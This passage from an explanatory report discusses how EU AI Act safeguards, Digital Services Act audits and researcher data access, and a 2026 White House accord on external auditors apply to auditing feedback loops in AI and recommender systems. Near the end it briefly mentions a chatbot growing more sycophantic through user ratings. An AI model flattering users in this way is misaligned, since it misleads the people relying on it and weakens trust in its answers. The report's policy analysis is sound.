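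The safeguards in Article 4a address much of the privacy objection, but they also make a long audit harder. A company may use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough. It must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. An auditor who wants to compare the first model with the fiftieth would therefore have to keep each round's group totals instead of the personal records. The company also can't give other parties access to the data, which may exclude an outside auditor unless the auditor works only with totals or legally counts as part of the company's own operation.

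The same text gives the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, stronger powers over the systems it supervises. The office can inspect a company's records, order access to a system, require the company to preserve data and appoint independent auditors. Preserving data could matter a great deal for a loop, because an auditor can't reconstruct past exposure once the company has deleted its logs.

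Social feeds fall mainly under another law, the Digital Services Act of 2022. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, their providers must assess serious risks, including discrimination, and consider how their recommenders and data practices contribute. They must also take reasonable steps to reduce those risks and pay for an independent audit every year.

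The Digital Services Act also lets approved researchers request internal data to study these risks, under detailed rules that took effect in October 2025. A researcher could ask for exposure logs broken down by group, although a platform can object on grounds of security or trade secrets. The Act doesn't specifically require a platform to record display probabilities or keep a frozen model for comparison. If the platform has never done either, researchers can't get those probabilities or that model by requesting data.

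### Existing audits and the White House accord

Platforms began publishing their audits under the Digital Services Act in late 2024. The auditor gives a positive or negative opinion on each of the platform's legal duties. An audit can establish whether a company carried out a risk assessment and whether its methods were reasonable. The auditor doesn't have to track a bias statistic across rounds of training, so a positive opinion isn't evidence that a loop is stable.

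Six American companies promised a different kind of audit in an accord they signed at the White House in September 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The promise is voluntary and sets no date for the auditors to finish. The companies also agreed to form internal safety teams, publish plans for technical safety controls, set minimum standards for those controls and aim to have a board committee review their compliance.

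None of these five commitments mentions fairness, user feedback or repeated training. An auditor could reasonably treat a chatbot's growing sycophancy as a safety problem and examine whether user ratings contributed to it. But a company could meet every commitment by having its current model tested for dangerous abilities, without anyone comparing groups of users or checking how far the model had drifted from the original human data.
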